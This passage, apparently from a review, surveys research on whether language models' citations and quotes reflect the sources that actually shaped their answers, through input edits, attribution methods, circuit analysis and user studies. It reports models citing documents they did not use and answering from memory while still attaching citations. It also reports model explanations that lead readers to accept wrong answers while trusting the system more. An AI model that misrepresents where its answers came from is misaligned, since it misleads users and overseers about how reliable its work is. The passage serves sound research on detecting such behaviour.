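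The 14.0% on Natural Questions is also far below the 57% for Command R+ on similar passages. The rule of one citation per sentence probably explains part of the difference, since replacing a good citation is a bigger change than adding a bad one. The models also differ, and Wallat and colleagues discarded every case where the phrase did not reappear, while Khan and Bhuyan kept them. Neither study shows how much each difference matters.

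None of the agents cited significantly more faithfully than the original model, and R-Search cited significantly less faithfully on RAGTruth, by 3.0 points. The reward had no term for citations, so there was little reason to expect an improvement. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 7 points. On Natural Questions and HAGRID, an improvement of that size would cut the original model's rate of unfaithful citations roughly in half, so the experiment could easily have missed a smaller but useful gain.

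Khan and Bhuyan also gave every model the same passages, although the agents had learned to run their own searches. Search-R1 declined to answer 42% of the Natural Questions items, compared with 30% for the original model, so the two models' rates are based on somewhat different sets of questions.

### What a moved marker shows

When the citation moves to the cartoon, the model is choosing its marker at least partly by matching words. The model could have known Ledger's name from training, or it could have read the name in the article, written the answer, and only then looked for a passage with similar wording. In the second case, the marker would be unfaithful even though the answer came from a document. The answer is the same in both runs, so the probe can't show whether it came from memory or from the article.

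The opposite error is a model passing the probe without having used the passage it cites. This could happen if the model answers from memory, checks carefully which passage supports the answer, and ignores the planted words.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the citations that moved can be read more charitably. The altered passage does contain the planted words, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. They did not check by hand how often this happened. They also always put the planted words at the end of a passage, where the words may have an unusually strong effect.

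Other evidence suggests that the choice of citation depends on more than content. *CITECHOICE* (2026), a causal audit of citation by search agents, turned the prose in 113 documents into lists without adding, removing or reordering any words. It estimated that this formatting change alone had an effect of 6.7 percentage points on citation.

No one appears to have published a version of the planting probe for exact quotes. A model would probably quote planted fragments less often than it cites them with markers, because it would have to present "Heath Ledger plays the" as its evidence, and a reader would notice that this proves nothing. A researcher could plant a complete sentence that states the answer, but then the altered passage would support the claim and quoting it would be reasonable. Removing or changing the evidence itself makes more sense for testing quotes.

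### Removing passages and measuring the change

ContextCite, a method from 2024, removes many random combinations of text from the context. As *ProvenAI* describes it, the method then fits a simple linear model to the results. In simplified form:

probability of the original answer ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

Here vᵢ is 1 if segment i is still in the context and 0 if not, b is a constant, and the weight wᵢ estimates how much that segment contributes. The fit favors setting most weights to zero. Removing high-weight segments lowers the answer's probability more than removing low-weight ones, so the weights capture some real influence.

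Removing several segments at once helps when a document repeats information. Suppose the invented filing gives revenue in both a sentence and a summary table, and the model's probability for "$412.0 million" is 0.92 if either copy remains but 0.12 if both are gone. Removing one copy at a time changes nothing, so both appear irrelevant. If each copy is present in a random half of the runs, the linear fit gives each a weight of about 0.40. These weights correctly show that the copies matter, but they would be the same whichever copy the model normally relies on.

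*ProvenAI* removes one whole document at a time and scores the result by comparing outputs:

influence = 0.8 × (change in the answer's words) + 0.2 × (change in the citations)

Both changes range from 0 to 1. A document counts as influential if its score reaches both the median for that question and a minimum threshold. The system labels a cited document "used" if it is influential and a "hallucinated citation" if it is not.

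In the earlier example, where seven uncited sources counted as influential and one cited source did not, the question was whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered yes and cited the right two documents.

The scores behind these labels are less informative than they appear. The average over the ten documents was 0.97 and no score can exceed 1, so even the lowest must have been about 0.65 or higher. Removing the supposedly weak source therefore also changed most of the answer's wording. Almost every score was close to 1, probably because small changes to the prompt led the model to rephrase its answer. High scores don't show that the model stopped answering yes. A useful control would be to delete something trivial and measure how much the wording changes, and a better score would compare the answers' meanings.

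This is also the only example the paper reports. Its main evaluation covered 7,405 questions with a small 3-billion-parameter model, but skipped the removal test because it needs about eleven runs per question. *ProvenAI* shows how to look for a gap between the text a model cites and the text that influences its answer, but doesn't measure how common that gap is.

### Asking the model which words mattered

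A quoted rationale is an extractive self-explanation, meaning the model itself selects the words that supposedly explain its answer. Researchers have tested other extractive self-explanations on classification tasks. In one test, the model blanks out the words it considers most important, then tries to answer from what remains. If it still gives the same answer, the blanked words were probably not all it relied on. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) found that results for this and other kinds of self-explanation depended heavily on the model and the dataset, so a good result on one task gives little reason to trust the explanations on another.

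*Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (2024) compared the words that models selected with words that people had marked and with explanations calculated from the models. The models' selections were closer to the human ones than to the calculated explanations. They correlated with the calculated explanations on objective tasks where particular words clearly determine the answer, but not reliably on tasks that require inferring what the text implies.

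The self-explanations were still at least as faithful as the calculated ones, and the words that people had marked did well too. The study suggests that models' selections are faithful because the models imitate human judgment. A person and a model will often respond to the same sentence, especially when a question has one obvious source. By this reasoning, a quote is more likely to identify the text that influenced the answer for "What was net revenue?" than for "Is this company in good financial health?"

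*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness are unsuitable for self-explanations. One reason is that a model can give different answers and explanations when it receives the same input twice, so a single run on an altered input proves little. Researchers should run both the original and the altered input several times, then check whether the outputs differ more between the two inputs than between runs of the same input.

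### Changing a fact in the source

A researcher can change the fact a sentence states instead of deleting the sentence. If the altered filing reports revenue of $437.0 million and the model answers "$437.0 million", the answer depends on the document. The filing still looks complete, which avoids some of the problems that deletion causes.

*Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) changes exactly one claim that determines the answer and leaves the title and unrelated content unchanged. The new value must be of the same type as the old one. A screening step then confirms that the original text did not establish the new answer, and that the edited text establishes it and no longer establishes the original answer. In the filing, this would mean changing every copy of the revenue figure, along with any growth rate or total from which a reader could calculate the old figure.

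Like deleting every copy, changing them all to the same value can't identify which passage the model used. Giving each copy a different value could:

| Model's answer | Likely source |
|---|---|
| $437.0 million | The quoted sentence, which now gives this figure |
| $451.0 million | The summary table, which now gives this figure |
| $412.0 million | Memory, or a copy that the researcher missed |

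Changing only the quoted copy makes the filing contradict itself, so the model may decline to answer or rely on a different passage than usual. Changing every copy can also alter the model's behavior. In the experiment by Jeripity Venkata, models nearly always gave the answer in the prompt when it contradicted what they knew. A model might therefore follow an edited filing even if it would have answered from memory when the filing agreed with what it knew. The test shows that the document can determine the answer, but not that it did so in the original run.

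*Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) uses the same method to test the reasons that systems give when they decide whether patients are eligible for clinical trials. When a system rejects a patient, the researchers extract its stated reasons, edit the patient's chart to remove them, check the edit, and run the same system again. If the system rejects the patient again, its stated reasons did not fully explain the decision.

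A similar test would work for the question of whether a company is financially healthy. Suppose the model answers no and quotes a sentence about falling revenue. A researcher could edit the filing so that revenue rises, then see whether the answer changes. If the answer is still no because of the company's debts, the quote was at best an incomplete explanation.

### Quoting before or after the answer

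A quote can affect the answer only if the model writes the quote first, so the order may matter. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) compared the two orders on 300 items from each of five classification datasets. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy.

| Dataset | Quote first | Answer first |
|---|---|---|
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 86.1% | 89.7% |
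| SciFact (scientific claims) | 83.3% | 87.0% |
| WikiAttack (personal attacks in comments) | 74.3% | 79.0% |
| Evidence Inference (medical trials) | 88.8% | 87.0% |
| HealthFC (health claims) | 78.3% | 83.5% |

They report that GPT-4 did significantly better on MultiRC, SciFact and HealthFC when it answered before quoting, while Gemini 1.5 Pro showed no significant differences. They nevertheless write in their introduction that the order does not matter. These results don't establish that quoting first generally makes models less accurate, because both models are old and the quote-first figures leave out responses without a valid quote, which made up 15% of GPT-4's responses on HealthFC and 40% on Evidence Inference.

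The study measures whether the answers are correct, not whether the models used the quotes to produce them. If quoting first did change GPT-4's accuracy, it must have changed some of its answers, and the quotes may have been the cause. But the prompts also gave different instructions, which could have changed the answers on their own. Gemini's accuracy stayed the same, but the quotes could still have corrected some of its answers and made others wrong.

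Elbakian and Carton also removed the evidence that people had marked. GPT-4's accuracy on SciFact fell to 63.3%, compared with 84.3% when it had the full text and did not have to give quotes. The model clearly depended on the documents, but this doesn't show that it depended on the words it quoted.

Even a quote that did not produce the answer can help flag a wrong answer. On SciFact, GPT-4's quotes had an average F1 of 0.76 against the human markings when its answer was correct and 0.11 when it was wrong. Part of this gap probably comes from items where the right answer is that the document has no relevant information. Annotators would have marked nothing in those documents, so any quote the model wrongly gave as support would score zero.

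### Changing a quote before the model answers

A more direct test is to stop the model after it writes its quote, edit the quote, and then let the model continue. Suppose the model has copied "Net revenue was $412.0 million in fiscal 2025" and a researcher changes the figure in the quote to $437.0 million but leaves the filing unchanged. If the model then answers "$437.0 million", its answer depends on the quote. If it answers "$412.0 million", it either took the figure from the filing or memory, or detected the error.

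No published experiment appears to have done exactly this with quotes. The closest is *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026), in which Li, Shi and Li tested the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. They made a second version of the supporting passages by replacing the answer to the question throughout with a false one of the same type, such as a different birthplace for Jimmy Fallon. Each model reasoned from one version and then had to answer from the other, with its earlier reasoning still in place.

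The models received the old reasoning in two ways. In continuation, it appeared as the model's own thinking, directly before the answer. In the other setup, a separate call contained the question, the old reasoning as ordinary text, and the current passages, in that order. The table shows how often the models gave the answer found in the current passages.

| Model and dataset | Continuation | Separate call |
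|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma4-E4B, HotpotQA | 13.6% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, HotpotQA | 14.1% | 60.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b, MuSiQue | 11.8% | 62.1% |
| Gemma4-E4B, MuSiQue | 9.5% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, MuSiQue | 10.7% | 40.7% |

In the continuation setup, the models usually repeated the outdated conclusion even though the passages they were given contradicted it. For two of the three models, the order of the inputs accounted for most of the gap between the setups.

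Deleting the reasoning would not have revealed this difference. When the reasoning and the passages agreed, deleting the reasoning reduced accuracy by similar amounts in both setups, within 4.7 points for the same model and dataset. A deletion test shows whether earlier text helps, but not whether the model follows that text or the document when they conflict.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues resembles quote editing even more closely. They took reasoning that had led four sizes of Qwen3 to correct answers and replaced the correct answer in it with the title of an irrelevant passage. The correct evidence was still in the context, but between 39.9% and 63.6% of the answers became wrong, and in 27.5% to 41.8% of cases the model answered with the inserted title.

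Text copied from the source can also produce about the same accuracy as reasoning. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an extract of similar length from the supporting sentences, accuracy stayed within 1.5 points on HotpotQA and rose by 2.2 to 2.7 points on MuSiQue. However, they used human annotations to choose those sentences, so a model's own quotes might not work as well.

These results suggest that a quote written before the answer often affects it, especially if the quote contains the answer. The models relied mostly on the last line of their reasoning, which normally states the conclusion. The revenue quote contains "$412.0 million", so a model could easily copy the figure from it. For the growth question, neither 6.6% nor 1.9% appears in the quote, so the model has to do a calculation and might go back to the filing for the numbers.

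The evidence is indirect, and most of the models were small. The largest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave the answer found in the current passages 58.4% of the time, but Li and colleagues tested it only with separate calls. A larger model might also be more likely to notice that a quote doesn't match the document.

If quotes do influence answers this much, a wrong quote can cause a wrong answer. A system that quotes first should therefore compare the quotes with the source before the model answers. Asking the model to check its own text may not be enough. Li and colleagues found that telling the model to verify its earlier reasoning left most conflicts uncorrected, but having it reason again from the current passages usually corrected them.

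A quote can affect the answer and still be a post-rationalization if the model remembers the revenue figure and picks a sentence that contains it. Changing the quote would then change the answer, even though memory had determined which sentence the model quoted. To detect this, a researcher would also have to change the figure in the filing before the model selects its quote. If the model quotes the new figure, repeats it in its answer, and also follows later edits to the quote, that is good evidence that the answer can come from the document through the quote. Because this evidence comes from altered runs, it supports only an inference about how the model produced the original answer.

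## Evidence from inside the model

Experiments that change a model's input show only how its output responds. Researchers who can read and change the model's internal values can look for the computation that produces a citation or copies a sentence. The most direct study of this kind suggests that name matching partly determines whether one small model cites a document, and that this process may be partly separate from the one that answers the question. The study covers source markers, and nobody appears to have done a similar study of exact quotes.

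### Attention heads, MLP layers and patching

A language model turns each token into a vector and updates that vector in a series of layers. Each layer has two parts:

- **Attention heads** move information between tokens. Each head assigns weights to the current token and the ones before it, and the tokens with the highest weights contribute most to the update. Researchers say that the head attends to those tokens.
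- **An MLP** (multilayer perceptron), also known as a feed-forward network, updates each token's vector separately.

*FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) describes attention as the way a model reads its documents and the MLPs as its main way of recalling what it learned in training. This is a useful first approximation, though the paper's results complicate it.

Activation patching tests whether part of a model matters for some behavior. Researchers run the model on two inputs, one that produces the behavior and one that doesn't, and save the internal values, or activations. They repeat one of the runs, but replace the activations of a single attention head, MLP or token position with those from the other run. If the output changes, that part carries information that affects the behavior.

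### How one model decides to cite

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss applied patching to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers with 32 heads each. They took short factual questions from the PopQA dataset and ran each one twice, once with a short document that contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an unrelated sentence of similar structure. They instructed the model to cite the document only if it used it. They also supplied the start of the answer ("The capital of Uganda is"), so the model only had to add the name and then either open a citation with "[" or end the sentence.

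They measured the model's preference as the difference between its scores for "[" and for the period, before the model converts scores into probabilities. The clean run has the relevant document and the corrupted run has the unrelated one. The effect of a patch is:

normalized score = (patched difference − corrupted difference) / (clean difference − corrupted difference)

Suppose the difference is 4 in the clean run and −2 in the corrupted run. If patching a clean head into the corrupted run raises the difference to −0.5, the score is 1.5 / 6 = 0.25, so the head restores a quarter of the gap. If patching a corrupted head into the clean run lowers the difference to 0.2, the score is 0.37, so corrupting that head removes 63% of the gap. The model would still be more likely to cite than not, because 0.2 is positive, so the 63% does not measure the share of citations removed.

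Van Dort and Heuss found a circuit with three rough stages. In the early layers, the model matches the entity in the question to the document. The first MLP changes the vector for "Uganda" in the document, and information from that position reaches "Uganda" in the question. Although the question has the same wording in both runs, patching the vector at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation behavior. That vector seems to encode that Uganda has already appeared in the document.

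Many heads and MLPs in the middle layers (roughly 10 to 20) each contribute a little. Restoring one of them typically recovered 10% to 30% of the gap, but corrupting a single head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of it. The model apparently cites only if several conditions hold together, so one failure can prevent a citation even though no single component can cause one.

Later components, including a head in layer 24, then make the model favor the marker over ending the sentence. Because the measure compares only two tokens, it can't show whether these components promote the marker or suppress the token that ends the sentence.

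If the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from there, the vector at the answer itself, "Kampala", should be central to the decision. Van Dort and Heuss report that it was not among the most decisive drivers. However, the model predicts the marker from the last token of the answer, so that token's vector must contain the decision by the final layer. They also describe the late signals as gathering there. The finding most plausibly means that the important signals come from elsewhere and meet at the answer.

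### Turning the circuit up and down

To check the circuit, van Dort and Heuss multiplied the outputs of the components they had found by a constant.

| Test | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missing citations, PopQA | 1.2 | More than 90% restored |
| Unwarranted citations, PopQA | 0.6 | 9 of 13 removed |
| Cites all the required documents and no others, HotpotQA | 1.2 | Rose from 0.1% to 2.4% |
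| Correct answer and correct citations, HotpotQA | 1.3 | Rose from 4 to 124 of 6,808 questions |

HotpotQA questions require facts from several documents. The relative gains on these questions are large, but the success rate is below 3%, which is far too low to be useful, even allowing for responses that lost credit because of their format, such as "from Document 1".

The multiplier controls how readily the model cites documents, but it doesn't make the model use the documents it cites. Across the full PopQA set, raising the multiplier produced more correct citations but also slightly more citations of irrelevant documents.

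Amplifying the components also raised the share of HotpotQA responses with the correct answer from 55% to 64%. This suggests that citing and answering are not entirely separate, although the amplified model may just have written longer responses that were more likely to contain the right words.

### How far the finding reaches

The relevant documents named the entity and also stated the answer, while the unrelated sentences would normally do neither. Testing a document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital would show whether the name alone can trigger a citation.

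Evidence from the same model suggests that a document on the right topic is often enough to get a citation, even if it doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a value, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. Llama-3.1-8B still gave the original value in 70 of the 446 cases they could classify, and they count these as answers from memory. It attached a citation to 94% of these claims, although the passages no longer contained the value, compared with 98% of the claims that matched the altered passages. Their prompt included worked examples in a citation format, so the model may have added citations mostly to match that format.

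Together, the two studies suggest that citing can be partly separate from answering, but the evidence for a separate mechanism comes from one 8-billion-parameter model reading one short document at a time. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not measure how much the two processes overlap. Quoting is also more complicated than producing a marker, because the model has to choose a passage and reproduce it.

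The label "matching" may also be inaccurate. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, examined heads that Qwen2.5-7B needs for adding and subtracting clock times. Disabling the selected heads damaged the model's answers, and restoring the leading head's activations in the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. However, this head carried general context from the prompt rather than the choice of operation. Moving its activation from an addition question to a subtraction question raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209, while a control that did not change the operation raised it by 1.338. The head in layer 15 could likewise be necessary for citing without checking anything about the document.

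### How a model copies text

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for the heads that copy from a document. They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that only this sentence answered. A head counted as copying a token if the token it attended to most was in the hidden sentence and was also the one the model was writing. Each head then received a score:

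retrieval score = (tokens of the hidden sentence that the head copied) / (all tokens of the hidden sentence)

Only about 3% to 6% of heads scored above 0.1. Disabling the highest-scoring heads severely impaired the models' ability to find the sentence, while disabling random heads did much less harm. In one test, the hidden sentence was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park in San Francisco. With some retrieval heads disabled, the model mentioned the sandwich but left out the park. With all of them disabled, it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge.

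Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, used patching to separate two kinds of copying. Token heads attend to the next token in the source and promote it. Concept heads attend to the end of a word that spans several tokens and carry its meaning. When the researchers disabled token heads, Llama-2-7B could no longer copy nonsense, and it paraphrased ordinary sentences instead of copying them. In one, it dropped "not without pleasure" and changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines". Disabling concept heads damaged translation but not verbatim copying. Results were similar in three of the four models and less clear in the fourth, Pythia-6.9B.

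This could explain some near-miss quotes, in which the model keeps the meaning but changes the words. A figure such as "$412.0" has no synonym, so copying it probably depends more on the token heads.

According to *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025), the original retrieval score may miss heads that find relevant text by its meaning. *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) adds that a fixed list of heads overlooks changes between generation steps.

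### Why accurate copying doesn't explain the choice

Once a model has begun its quote with "Net revenue was", a token head can find those words in the filing, attend to the next one and promote "$412.0", and continue this way to the end of the quote. The head starts copying after the model has picked the opening words, so it would do the same whether the model chose the sentence because it had read the figure there, because it remembered the figure and looked for a match, or because this was the first sentence about revenue.

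The hidden-sentence test reveals little about that choice, because its text contains only one relevant sentence, whereas a filing may contain dozens of sentences about revenue. Wu and colleagues did see cases in which the retrieval heads were active but focused on the wrong part of the text, and the model extracted something irrelevant.

Copying activity also doesn't show where the answer came from. Basu, Morariu and colleagues (2025), in *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering*, compared how three models answer from a document and from memory. To study answers from the document, they replaced the correct answer in the text with a plausible alternative, such as New York for Seattle. To make the models fall back on memory, they replaced the correct answer with something meaningless, such as a dash.

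Patching about 10 attention heads was enough to disrupt answers from the document, while answers from memory depended on more than 30 heads and more heavily on MLPs. The most important components for the two kinds of answer overlapped little. Even when the model answered from memory, the heads that normally point to the answer in the document still attended strongly to it, so a model can attend to a passage without taking its answer from it.

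The small overlap between the two sets of components might eventually help to show which source a model used. But Basu and colleagues made the document conflict with the model's memory. When a filing agrees with that memory, both sets could be active at once.

### Attribution from internal signals

Some researchers skip the circuit and use internal signals to estimate which text influenced an answer. An early method for retrieval-augmented generation was MIRAGE, which Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built in two steps:

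1. For each token of the answer, compare the model's probabilities for the next token with and without the documents, and keep the tokens for which they differ most.
2. For each of those tokens, use gradients, which measure how sensitive an output is to small changes in the input, to find the words in the documents that favored it over the token the model would have written without them.

The first step uses a standard measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ:

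shift = Σ P(token | with documents) · ln[P(token | with documents) / P(token | without documents)]

Suppose the next token is either "$412.0" or something else, and the model gives "$412.0" a probability of 0.92 with the filing in its prompt. Without the filing, the probability might be 0.01 for an obscure company, a shift of 3.96, and 0.80 for a famous one, a shift of 0.06. MIRAGE could then leave the famous company's revenue without a source even if the model took the figure from the filing.

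MIRAGE agreed with human judgments in up to 86.7% of cases, averaged over five languages. But the raters judged whether a document supported the answer, so this figure measures plausibility.

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) use attention weights to estimate how much each passage influenced an answer. Their method learns how much weight to give each attention head by removing random pieces of text from training examples and measuring the effect. A plain average over all heads is unreliable because many heads attend to irrelevant words. Once trained, the method can estimate the influence of each passage on a new answer without removing anything. It performs about as well as methods that remove text many times for every answer, and runs several times faster. But because it learns to predict the effect of removal, it shares the weakness of removal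 tests when a document repeats a fact.

Dassen and colleagues studied activity inside two Llama models as they wrote the number of a source. MLP activity was stronger when the citation was correct, perhaps because the model was checking the document against information stored in its weights. If MLPs only supplied stored information and attention supplied information from the documents, strong MLP activity should instead be a warning sign. A language model had labeled each citation by whether the document supported the sentence, so the method detects unsupported citations, not whether the model used the cited document.

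*The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's internal vectors with and without the documents to look for traces of text the model saw in training. The paper states that this method does not certify which source a particular answer used.

Abbas and colleagues tested ten attribution methods against the labels from their altered passages. They scored each method by how well it ranked claims from memory above claims from the passages, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best methods compared the model's probabilities at the disputed token with and without the passages, and averaged 0.79 across six models. Methods that measured the influence of whole passages averaged between 0.59 and 0.67, and a check of whether the passages supported the claim averaged 0.51. In a separate test on one model, ContextCite scored 0.507.

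Even the best methods mainly detected what the model had already learned in training. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the original value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but for 191 of those it gave the altered value when it had the altered passages. The token's probability with the passages present was almost useless for determining where the claim came from.

Abbas and colleagues did not run methods that read attention or internal vectors, so a better signal may exist inside the model. Finding it would require access to the model's parameters, which the developers of most leading commercial models do not give to outsiders.

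## Studies of readers who check answers against quotes

People who use a question-answering system can rarely inspect the model, so they must judge each answer from the text they see. Quotes are useful if they lead readers to accept more correct answers and reject more wrong ones. User studies measure four outcomes that are easy to confuse: how long readers take to check an answer, how many errors they catch, how much they trust the system and how useful they find it. Quotes and similar aids usually make checking faster. The evidence on whether they help readers catch errors is mixed, and a model's own explanation of its answer can make readers much worse at catching them.

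### Faster to check, but less useful

*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) compared answers made of quotes with answers that reword their sources. Its 480 questions included Google searches and requests for medical advice. GPT-4 first wrote a quoted answer, in which 82% of the words were exact quotes on average. It then rewrote that answer as a paraphrase, as a shorter answer that could draw conclusions from the quotes, and as a version that could add information. The study also tested plain search extracts and two systems that can look for citations after writing an answer. It timed 31 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers as they judged whether the citations supported everything in each sentence.

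A paraphrased sentence took over 40% longer to check than a quoted one, and sentences from one of the systems that added citations afterwards took about three times as long. The annotators had instructions to trust that every quotation was word for word, so these times hold only if software has already checked the wording.

The time saving applies to answers that consist of quotes. A system that writes freely and puts quotes beside its answer is closer to the version that draws conclusions, whose sentences took longer to check than quoted ones. The saving also shrinks when the whole answer is timed. Quoted answers averaged 57 words and answers that drew conclusions averaged 33, yet readers took about as long or somewhat longer to check the shorter answers in full.

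Quoted answers were less useful to readers. About a quarter of those sampled received less than the top usefulness rating. One question asked whether the directors of two films came from the same country. The quoted answer identified one director as Argentine and the other as British but didn't state that their countries were different. Among the lower-rated answers to questions that require combining several sources, 52.5% left the conclusion unstated in this way. Others were too long, or used words like "bicameral" when the question asked for an explanation for a third-grader.

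When a quoted answer received less than the top rating, the concluding version received the top rating 89.6% of the time. Some of that improvement is probably chance, because the comparison includes only quoted answers that scored below the top. GPT-4 wrote the concluding version from the quoted answer, without seeing the sources again. A developer can apparently recover much of the lost usefulness by adding this second step, and can still show the quotes.

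Worledge and colleagues also report that usefulness rises by as much as 200% as answers move away from their sources. They measured that gain against raw search extracts, which averaged 236 words, so it overstates how much usefulness a reader gives up by choosing quoted answers.

Links to individual facts also save time. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write summaries of basketball games in which a reader could hover over a number to see the statistic it came from. Sixty people recruited online each checked two summaries with these links and two without. With the links, they took 20% less time on average, felt 5% more confident and found the task 14% easier.

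### Catching wrong answers

The links made no difference to how often people found errors. To plant an error, the researchers replaced one link with a link to a different statistic that had a similar value. The number still matched the linked field, but the field was the wrong one, much as an exact quote can fail to support its claim. Readers worked faster with the links and didn't miss more of these errors, which is mildly encouraging. But each condition had only about 60 faulty summaries, so the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points in either direction.

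Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found a much larger effect on errors. They asked 80 online participants to judge whether claims were true, using claims that other people had written to be hard to verify. Some participants saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and others saw ChatGPT's explanation of whether the claim was true, based on those passages. The two groups were about equally accurate overall (73% with passages and 74% with explanations), and the explanations cut the time per claim from 2.53 minutes to 1.01. However, the groups' accuracy differed when the claims were divided by whether ChatGPT's verdict was correct.

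| What participants saw | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| ChatGPT's arguments for and against | 73% | 56% |

Readers given a wrong explanation did worse than readers who had no help. Showing the passages alongside the explanation didn't clearly fix this, although participants spent 2.7 minutes per claim and so presumably read them. Presenting arguments for both sides reduced the harm from wrong verdicts but also removed much of the benefit of correct ones.

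Participants often wrote that an explanation was convincing, "especially with quotes from the retrieved passages", even when the quotes or the reasoning were wrong. This is the most direct evidence that quotes can make a wrong answer more persuasive, but it comes from participants' comments. The study didn't compare explanations with and without quotes, and each condition had only 16 people. Software that checked quotes would have removed the ones that ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) invented, but not the genuine quotes it used to support bad reasoning.

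Highlighting can have a similar effect. In highlighted chain of thought (*HoT*), a model marks the facts in its reasoning that come from the question. *HoT* (2025) reports that, in a test of 240 responses, readers took nearly 25% less time with the highlights. However, they recognized only 54.8% of the wrong answers as wrong, a lower rate than readers who saw responses without highlights.

A larger study, *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), gives the clearest comparison of the four outcomes. In it, 162 members of the US public checked answers about three articles on wildlife conservation. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer in a keyword search, and the third had a language model's explanation.

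The published averages make it possible to estimate how each group treated correct and wrong answers. Let h be the share of correct answers that a group accepted and d the share of wrong answers that it rejected. Then:

accuracy = 0.7h + 0.3d

acceptance = 0.7h + 0.3(1 − d)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d = 0.5 + (accuracy − acceptance) / 0.6. The table marks these results as estimates because the share of wrong answers may have varied slightly between groups.

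| Measure | Full article | Three paragraphs | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgment | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Overall accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Correct answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers rejected (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Trust in the AI that gave the answers (out of 7) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
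| Usefulness of the aid (out of 5) | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.5 |

Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. But readers of explanations missed the most wrong answers, more than half of them, while giving the answering system the highest trust ratings and their aid the highest usefulness rating.

The paragraphs saved time without this problem, though they made readers somewhat too suspicious, perhaps because three paragraphs don't always contain enough to confirm a correct answer. When answers were lists or summaries, readers of explanations were significantly less accurate than readers of the full article. Readers of paragraphs were also less accurate, but that difference could be due to chance.

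Irons and colleagues gave the explanations an unfair advantage. They prompted the model to justify each answer, but told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. Readers might be more skeptical if they knew the model had been asked to argue for the answer.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people relied less on incorrect answers and more on correct ones when the answers came with sources. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, reports that explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. The review distinguishes features that make an answer easier to check from features that make it look more authoritative.

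Readers can compare a quote with the claim, as they can a retrieved passage, because both are text from the source. But a quote is also like an explanation, because a model selected it to support its answer. The good results for passages may therefore not apply to quotes. Irons and colleagues gave readers whole paragraphs that a search program had chosen. Someone who reads one sentence picked by the answering model is less likely to see text that contradicts the answer.

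### How a quote can raise trust without raising accuracy

Readers may treat the presence of a quote as proof. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), people rated answers with one citation as more trustworthy than answers with none, but five citations raised trust no more than one did. Readers who weighed the evidence in each source would probably trust five more than one. However, people trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, so at least some noticed when a source didn't fit. That probably won't protect them from a misleading quote from the right company's filing, because the quote will look relevant.

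Readers may also check only that the words are genuine. The comments that Si and colleagues collected fit this, but the basketball study counts against it. Its participants had to notice that a real number came from the wrong statistic, and they did so as often with links as without. However, they knew that a summary might contain an error and earned money for each correct judgment, so they had more reason to look for a mismatch than someone who just wants to know a company's revenue.

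Finally, readers may never read the text around a quote. Worledge and colleagues cite an answer about the minerals in lithium batteries. Its first quote describes how manufacturers isolate lithium metal, and its second reads "These uses consume more than three-quarters of lithium production". In the source, "these uses" are products such as heat-resistant glass and batteries, but a reader can learn this only by opening the source. Such cases seem rare, since the researchers confirmed only three quotes taken out of context among 1,383 sampled citations in quoted answers. But they examined only citations that an annotator had already rejected, so the count leaves out any misleading quotes that the annotators accepted.

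How often people open sources seems to depend heavily on the task. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) measured how people used references in several chat systems. ChatGPT had the highest rates of hovering over references and clicking on them, at about 22% and 12%. Satisfaction was still mostly above 4.0, including for systems with less accurate references.

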